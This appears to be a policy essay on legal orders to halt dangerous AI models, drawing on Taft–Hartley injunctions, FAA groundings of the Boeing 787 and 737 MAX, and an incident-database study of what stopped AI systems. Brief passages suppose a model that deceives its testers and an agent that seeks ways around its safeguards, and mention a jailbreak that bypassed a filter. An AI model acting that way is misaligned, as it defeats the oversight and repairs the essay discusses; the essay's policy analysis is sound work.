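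The threat of a perjury charge probably deters executives from lying about copies they know of, but it does not help with a copy they have never heard of, or one that an engineer has trained further until outsiders can no longer recognise it.

During a temporary halt, the company has to keep the weights so that it can restart the model. It must therefore prove that the model is not running anywhere, but an inspector can check that only in the data centres the government knows about.

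### Weights that people abroad have already downloaded

If the model is open-weight, a US court can order an American developer, and American websites that distribute the files, to take them down. That stops downloads from those sites, but people who already have a copy can keep running it, altering it and passing it on. Barnett and colleagues write that preventing the use of powerful weights is "very challenging" once they are public.

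Even people in the United States may be outside the order if they downloaded the software before it was issued. Lexplug's *Paramount Pictures Corp. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc* (1998) describes an injunction against the publisher of *The Joy of Trek*, an unauthorised book about Star Trek. The publisher had already shipped nearly 6,000 copies to distributors and shops. The court held that the injunction did not bind these buyers, because they had completed their purchases before it existed.

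Orders against the websites that distribute models would at least slow the models' spread, but Perez found no instrument aimed at these sites. The EU's highest court used this approach against Google in 2014, requiring it to remove certain links from searches for a person's name, although the original newspaper page stayed online. Courts disagree about whether such orders should apply worldwide. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order against Google in 2017, but the EU court declined to require worldwide removal in 2019.

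The best-known American attempt to hold back dangerous technical information was *United States v. Progressive*. In March 1979, the government sued The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, to stop an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons.

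Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction even though he knew that the First Amendment makes an order against publication, called a prior restraint, very hard to justify. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government could contribute to a nuclear war that would leave nobody to exercise those rights.

The injunction did not bind Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, who described similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. In September the government obtained a restraining order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print the letter. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter the next day. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive published Morland's article that November.

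Publication elsewhere defeated the order in about six months, even though each new publisher needed a printing press. People can copy a model's weights much faster. The copies are also more dangerous in one respect, because a reader of Morland's article still had to build a bomb, while anyone who downloads a model can use it immediately.

The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, so the free-speech question remains open. A developer ordered by a court not to publish weights would certainly raise it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government could reply that nobody reads a file of billions of numbers for its ideas, so weights are more like a machine than an article. But researchers do publish weights for others to study, and a judge might well find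 that fact persuasive. The objection is weaker against an order to stop running a hosted model, since the company is not trying to publish the weights.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of reported incidents gives some idea of who stops AI systems in practice. It uses the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue of harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then read reports on the other 1,400 without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop had been possible. Excluding 187 incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

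Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, or 80 percent. The other 241 break down as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency or official ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff worked in real time | 32 |

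Courts stopped the system in only 3.4 percent of all the incidents. In 2022, for example, a Brazilian court ordered a halt to facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Companies stopped systems more often. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it was posting racist messages.

The 80 percent figure depends partly on what counts as a stop. The study counts Uber's decision to suspend its driverless tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. It does not count a shopping mall's decision to dock its security robots a few days after one ran into a child. The reason given for excluding the mall case is that the harm was already over, but that was equally true of the Uber crash.

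In 340 of the 972 incidents where the system was not stopped, somebody could have stopped it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal power or the technology was missing. Perez divides these 632 by type of harm and by how independently the system acted.

| Incidents | Legal power missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By harm:** economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
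| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| **By system:** not an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The obstacle was usually legal, but for physical harm and for agents it was technical. The evidence about agents is thin, because only six of the 30 technical gaps in the last row involve software agents. The rest involve 15 vehicles, eight robots and one other system. Perez also did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the two models were less reliable at judging a system's autonomy than at identifying what had stopped it.

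The overall result depends heavily on the rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Claude cited that rule in 331 of the 506 cases where legal power was missing. Leaving those out gives

506 − 331 = 175 legal gaps against 126 technical ones,

or 58 percent instead of 80. Counting them as technical gaps would reverse the result, to 175 against 457. Perez accepts that some readers would classify many of these cases as technical, because nobody can reliably screen such content in advance.

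In about 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60 percent. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, those rates correspond to 0.46 and 0.32. There is no agreement rate for the split between law and technology. Perez settled the hardest disagreements personally and used fixed rules for the rest. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the models had agreed, and changed five.

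The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83 percent had no stop. But the database records things that went wrong, so it may miss companies that quietly shut a system down in time.

To close the technical gap for agents, Perez would require whoever controls each of the six places in a running agent to maintain a working way to stop it, well before any emergency.

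### An order that takes a service away

A successful AI halt takes services away from the public, whereas a successful Taft–Hartley injunction restores what a stoppage had interrupted, as when the ports reopened in 2002.

A mistaken order would therefore harm different people. When a judge wrongly stops a strike, employees lose bargaining power for up to 80 days, but shipping continues. Wrongly halting a model would take a service away from users who need it, most of whom are not in court. Government lawyers in a labour case represent the public's interest in keeping the service running. In an AI case they would be asking the judge to cut it off, so a hospital that relied on the model would need its own lawyer.

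The closest AI equivalent of the emergency injunction would be an order to keep a model running, for example if a company threatened to withdraw it from hospitals during a contract dispute. To justify a halt, the government should have to show that running the model is more dangerous than losing it, a comparison that a Taft–Hartley judge never has to make.

A halt can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. For two weeks, the June order took Claude Mythos 5 away from the cyber-defenders using it, while attackers could still use whatever other tools they had.

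Stopping one machine can also remove a safeguard on another. In July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Its lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut the engine down, following the railway's instructions. But that engine supplied the air brakes, and the driver had not applied enough hand brakes to hold the train without them. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and 47 people died.

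Perez uses the disaster to argue that the law must also deal with the condition a system is left in after it is stopped. An agent that balances a power grid might be doing something equally important that only its operators understand, so an official halting it remotely should ask them first if there is time.

American rules require hospitals, banks and power companies to plan for emergencies, but Perez found none that requires them to be able to operate without AI. Perez proposes a duty to maintain a minimum service, such as triaging patients or authorising payments. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

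A halt also does more harm the longer a model has been in use. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when the June order arrived, so most customers could probably go back to what they had used the week before. Halting a model after two years would be far more disruptive, which is a good reason to look for dangers before release.

### Narrower orders

A partial order like the one Justice Douglas wanted in the steel strike is often easier with software, because a company can block one function without shutting down anything else.

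The federal car-safety regulator's 2023 recall of about two million Teslas left every car on the road. The problem was a steering feature, and the company fixed it with a software update that added driver warnings and restrictions. An AI company could similarly block requests for attack code and leave the rest of its model available. Chan and colleagues, whom Perez cites, have proposed separate channels for AI agents, so that a provider could cut off the agents while people kept using the service.

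A block on one function is only as effective as the filter that enforces it. The Fable 5 jailbreak showed that such a filter can be bypassed, so officials would need evidence that the filter worked.

The order could instead cut off particular users. A Chinese technical document for generative AI services, for example, requires providers to suspend a user who enters unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. Suspending users does little to stop an attacker who opens a new account. The company also has to know which users the order covers, and Anthropic did not know this in June.

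A third possibility is to limit access to people the company has vetted. Barnett and colleagues call this structured access and see no technical obstacle to it. OpenAI restricted access inside the company in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the most serious level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved Astra into isolated test environments, but continued to develop it. But vetting gives whoever chooses the trusted users a lot of power over their competitors.

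If officials know which capability is causing the danger, they should halt only that capability. In the first hours they may not know, so they might need to halt the whole system for a day or two and then narrow the order.

### Rivals and the industry-wide test

A halt achieves less if other companies offer the same capability. Suppose again that a dangerous system does $10 million of harm an hour, and that halting it costs its users and owner $1 million an hour. If nine in ten attackers can switch to a rival's model, the halt prevents only

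$10 million × 0.1 = $1 million of harm an hour,

which is no more than it costs. Some honest users would switch too, which would reduce the cost as well.

Judge Marovitz in Chicago treated the other grain elevators simply as a reason to refuse the injunction. In an AI case, alternatives to the halted model make a halt easier on users but less effective against attackers, who can switch too. A halt is more likely to work when the model has no alternatives, but that is also when it most hurts the people who need the model.

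A judge should hear evidence about rival models, such as the eight that Anthropic tested. The government could respond by asking the court to halt all of them, but a foreign developer might ignore the order.

Taft–Hartley's requirement that a stoppage affect a substantial part of an industry would not solve this problem. If an AI statute required a model to have a substantial share of the market before it could be halted, a small laboratory could release a very dangerous model and be exempt because it had few customers.

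The Taft–Hartley test favors an injunction when a stoppage affects much of an industry, and that reasoning would be backwards for a widely used AI model. In 1959, the court had more reason to act because most of the steel industry was idle. If most hospitals relied on one AI model, the government would have a reason to hesitate before switching it off, because its order would cause the kind of stoppage that Congress wrote the Act to end.

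## What should happen during the pause, and when it runs out?

The pause after a halt order should produce evidence about whether the model is safe to run again. If the evidence is not ready when the order runs out, a judge should decide whether the danger continues. Under Taft–Hartley the injunction ends after 80 days, and the same rule for AI could put a model back online while it is still dangerous.

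### Why a fixed limit suits a strike

A strike costs employees their wages and the employer its sales, so both sides have a reason to settle. That pressure returns as the 80-day injunction nears its end, because the union can strike again if there is no settlement. In its 1959 steel opinion (reprinted by Justia), the Supreme Court described the Act's purpose as keeping vital production going "for a time while further efforts were made to settle the dispute."

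A flaw in a model will be unchanged on day 80 unless somebody has worked on it. The government and the developer can negotiate a deal, but the deal does not remove the flaw, and the people at risk take no part in negotiating it.

The developer loses revenue every day its model is offline. But the officials who ordered the halt lose very little by waiting, and they would be blamed if they released a model that then did serious harm.

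The pause is useful only if people act during it. The developer can repair the model, and independent testers can try to break the repair. Software companies can fix the weaknesses the model is best at finding, which reduces the danger even if nobody changes the model. Congress can decide whether anyone should be allowed to run such a model.

### Two airliners with no return date

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, handles dangerous aircraft differently. It grounds them without an end date and lets them fly again once their operators have made a specified fix.

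In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, one parked in Boston and one flying over Japan. The FAA grounded the 787 on 16 January. Before flying it again, operators had to show that the batteries were safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA regulators ground all Boeing 787 Dreamliners* (2013). The order, published in the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013), required them to modify the battery system, or take other action, by a method that the manager of the agency's Seattle certification office approved. So Boeing and the airlines knew from the first day who would judge the fix.

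Boeing submitted a plan on 17 February. The FAA approved it on 12 March, authorised test flights two weeks later and approved the final version on 19 April, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013). A new directive allowed modified aircraft to fly from 26 April, day 100 of the grounding. By 5 June all 50 of the 787s in service had the new batteries.

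Nobody had yet found out why the old batteries failed, but Boeing had narrowed the cause of the short circuit to four or five possibilities and designed a fix to cover all of them. The new directive, FAA (2013), describes three layers of protection. The first made a failure in any one battery cell less likely, and the second made it harder for a failure to spread to other cells. The third was a sealed steel enclosure that would vent heat and gas outside the aircraft.

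An AI developer that does not know why its agent misbehaves could also add layers of protection, such as retraining the model, limiting its tools and monitoring what it does. But unlike a battery in an enclosure, a capable agent might look for a way around these protections, and people who attack a model's safeguards do look for one.

The 737 MAX took much longer. Two crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the type on 13 March 2019, two days after China and a day after the European regulator, as Perez notes. Its order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), took effect at once and remained in force until the agency rescinded or changed it. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing.

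The order also allowed permits for flights without passengers, including test flights. An AI halt needs a similar exception, because a developer that cannot run its model cannot test a repair. The halt order could let the developer run the model in an isolated environment without customer access.

The main fault was in automatic flight-control software and the way it interacted with a sensor and the pilots. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records who checked the repair:

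- FAA staff tested how the new software handled failures, audited Boeing's development process and flew the aircraft.
- Crews from four airlines took part in tests of how much work the aircraft demanded of pilots.
- Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe joined the FAA in evaluating the new pilot training.
- An advisory board with members from NASA, the Air Force and other bodies reviewed Boeing's changes. None of them had worked on the aircraft's original certification.

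The advisory board was important because the FAA had approved the faulty design in the first place, so it had a reputation to protect.

The agency lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, day 616. The FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020) still required repairs to existing American aircraft before they could fly. Each also had to pass a sensor test and make a flight to check that it was ready, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*.

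An 80-day limit would have ended the groundings of the Boeing 787 and 737 MAX before anyone had approved a complete repair. Day 80 of the 787 grounding was 6 April 2013, two days before Boeing submitted its final plan. Day 80 of the 737 MAX grounding was 1 June 2019, about five months before the first round of software failure tests ended.

The weakness of an open-ended order is that the agency can take as long as it likes. Anyone with a substantial interest in the 737 MAX order could ask a federal appeals court to review it, but only until 12 May 2019, 60 days after it was issued. A company that thought the FAA was stalling in 2020 would have had to find another legal route.

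Aviation regulators can also check a repair against written safety standards. Boeing had to show that the 787 met such standards, including nine requirements specific to its batteries. The batteries still failed, so the standards were inadequate, but the FAA could tighten them and test the new design against them. AI models have no comparable binding standards, so a successful repair would show that the developer had fixed one fault, but not that the whole model was safe.

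### How long does it take to test a model?

Outside testers have usually had between a few days and a few weeks with a new model before its release. The blogger miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and spot-checking its work. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks on OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days to assess GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

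These figures are the time developers allowed before a launch, and a thorough test may need much more. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends at least 20 business days (about four weeks) to test for most of the serious risks it covers.

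Checking a company's practices as well as its model takes longer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of audit. The least demanding takes a few weeks to a few months, and the next takes months at a minimum. METR's second assessment of risks inside AI companies ran from August to October 2026, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

Long tests can still miss things. Anthropic says US and British government testers, private organisations and its own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Yet within three days of the release, the government had learned of the bypass Amazon's researchers found.

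Testing one specified repair should be quicker than evaluating a new model, because the testers know where to start. Suppose they need the four weeks that the EU code recommends, and a judge needs ten days to hear the results. An 80-day halt then leaves

80 − 28 − 10 = 42 days

for the developer to make the repair. If the first repair fails and the testers need another four weeks, only 14 of those days remain for both attempts. Eighty days is therefore a reasonable period for a simple repair, with little room for a second try. It is too short for a full audit of a company that has lost control of its agents.

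### The June halt on a Taft–Hartley calendar

The June 2026 halt ended long before any Taft–Hartley deadline would have mattered. The table counts days from 12 June, when the directive took effect, and relies on Anthropic's account of the actual events.

| Day | Date in 2026 | Taft–Hartley deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June | Clock starts | Anthropic withdrew both models |
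| 14 | 26 June | None | The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 18 | 30 June | None | The government lifted the controls |
| 19 | 1 July | None | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 60 | 11 August | Board's second report | Models already back |
| 75 | 26 August | Last day for the vote | Models already back |
| 80 | 31 August | Last day to certify the vote | Models already back |

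Fable 5 was back 61 days before the 80-day limit. A Taft–Hartley injunction would not have kept it offline until August, because a court must discharge the injunction once the parties settle. An 80-day maximum can therefore leave plenty of time for a small repair, and a legislature should not treat it as the normal length of a halt.

Anthropic's experience is much weaker evidence about serious dangers, because the company needed only one new classifier to block the reported jailbreak. If a model had learned to deceive its testers, the developer might not know how to repair it, and the testers might not be able to tell whether a repair had worked.

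The example also cannot show how a deadline would have affected each side's behavior. Officials might have taken longer if they had been given until 31 August, and the company might have offered the government less if it had known it would get its models back on that date.

The new evidence may not have ended the halt. Perez describes a staged return that depended on evidence, which fits the government's tests of the new classifier. But Anthropic announced its promises to the government on the day the controls ended, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce." If a statute made release depend on published test results, officials would have less chance to trade release for unrelated promises.

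### What could replace the board, the vote and the report?

Unlike a Taft–Hartley board, a board for AI halts should be free to make recommendations. It should report whether the model is dangerous and what repair would be enough, and it should publish the conditions for repair within the first two weeks so that the developer knows what standard to meet.

The obvious source of expert staff is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing centre. In May, Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether it had enough resources to review every model that might arrive within a proposed 90-day window, citing an observation that companies had recently released six models in three months. Halts would presumably be much rarer than releases, so the centre could probably handle them.

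Independence is a bigger problem. The centre belongs to the department that ordered the June halt, and the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. As with the 737 MAX, the board should include experts who had no part in approving the model, and they should have had no part in halting it either.

Even an experienced regulator may need outside help. In 2013, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that FAA staff "have not been able to keep pace with industry changes." An FAA official told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the agency had learned a great deal from battery experts outside aviation.

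Private evaluators have much of the expertise, but they depend on the companies for access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought, the text they write while working through a problem. But any company could have left the project without the public finding out, and each could remove its own non-public information from the report. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which removals it challenged.

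An AI board would need the power to demand testimony and documents, as a Taft–Hartley board can, and the ability to test the model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes the ability to switch off safety filters even at its lowest level of audit. With the filters on, testers may learn only how well the filters work, not what the model can do without them.

A test of the developer's proposed repair could replace the last-offer vote. The developer would submit the final version of its repair by about day 40, and the board would publish whether it met the conditions. Like employees voting on a last offer, board members might find it safer to say no, which is another reason to set the conditions in writing before the developer starts work.

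Outsiders could also comment on the repair. The FAA gave the public about six weeks to comment on its proposed 737 MAX repairs, but it skipped advance comment on the 787 repair so the aircraft could return sooner. A week would probably be enough for security researchers to point out obvious gaps in an AI repair, if they could see what the developer had changed.

The report to Congress should come earlier than it does under Taft–Hartley, where the president reports only after the injunction has ended. A report on day 60 of an AI halt would reach Congress while the order was still in force, with twenty days left. That is very little time to pass a law, but some dangers call for one. If a model is dangerous because it is extremely good at designing weapons, for example, there may be no fault to repair, and legislators should then decide who may use it, if anyone.

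### What should happen on day 80?

A legislature has three main choices for a halt that a judge has approved. Under automatic release, the order ends on the last day regardless of the model's state. Under automatic renewal, it continues until the government lifts it. Under court renewal, it ends unless a judge finds on new evidence that the danger continues. The table shows how each rule would work in three difficult situations.

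| Rule | Nobody can fix the hazard in time | The government stalls | The developer withholds evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | The dangerous model returns | The model returns | The developer gets the model back by waiting |
| Automatic renewal | The model stays offline | The model may stay offline indefinitely | The model stays offline |
| Court renewal | The model stays offline if the government proves the danger | The model returns if the government has no fresh evidence | The model may return for lack of proof |

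Automatic release presses the government to finish its work before the last day, so it is the best of the three rules for preventing official delay. But it also lets an uncooperative developer simply wait for the pause to end. Labour law can tolerate this because strikes are normally lawful, and Congress accepted that a strike might resume after an injunction. Dock strikes did resume after six of seven injunctions. That level of risk is unacceptable for a model that can help people attack power stations.

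Automatic renewal is similar to how the FAA grounds aircraft, and it puts the pressure on the developer. It is the safest rule when a repair takes longer than expected, as with the 737 MAX. But it depends on officials wanting the product back in service once it is safe. The FAA said that grounding the 787 was a significant economic burden and that it wanted the aircraft flying again as soon as possible. An administration with a grudge against an AI company could prolong the pause by repeatedly asking for more tests.

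Because the order lapses unless the court renews it, the government has a reason to gather fresh evidence during the pause. The developer also has a reason to make a convincing repair, since it otherwise risks another period offline. If the hazard can't be fixed quickly, the judge can renew the order for another fixed period, perhaps 60 days, and then hear the evidence again.

This rule works only if judges scrutinize each request for renewal. If they approved renewals as readily as courts granted Taft–Hartley injunctions, renewal would in effect be automatic. The judge should have the board's test results and hear from the people who ran the tests. The government should also have to explain what it has done since the last hearing. If it has not tested a repair that the developer submitted weeks ago, the judge should normally let the order lapse.

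Court renewal is hardest when a developer withholds evidence, because the government has to prove a danger using information the developer controls. California has complained about this in its suit against OpenAI. A statute could let the judge order access to the model and suspend the time limit on the pause until the developer complies. The judge could also assume that any test results the developer refuses to hand over would hurt its case. But officials might call every refused request obstruction, so the judge should first decide whether they need the material.

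But repeated renewals could turn a temporary order into a permanent ban that Congress never voted for. A limit on renewals would prevent that, but the law would still need a rule for whether the model is released or kept offline after the last one. Releasing a model because Congress had failed to act would be hard to justify if a judge had just found, after a proper hearing, that it still endangered lives. Allowing further renewals seems less risky, provided the government has to prove its case each time and the judge sends each finding to Congress.

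The judge should also consider at every renewal whether a narrower order would now be enough. Some uses may be safe long before the whole model is, as officials decided about Mythos 5 in June.
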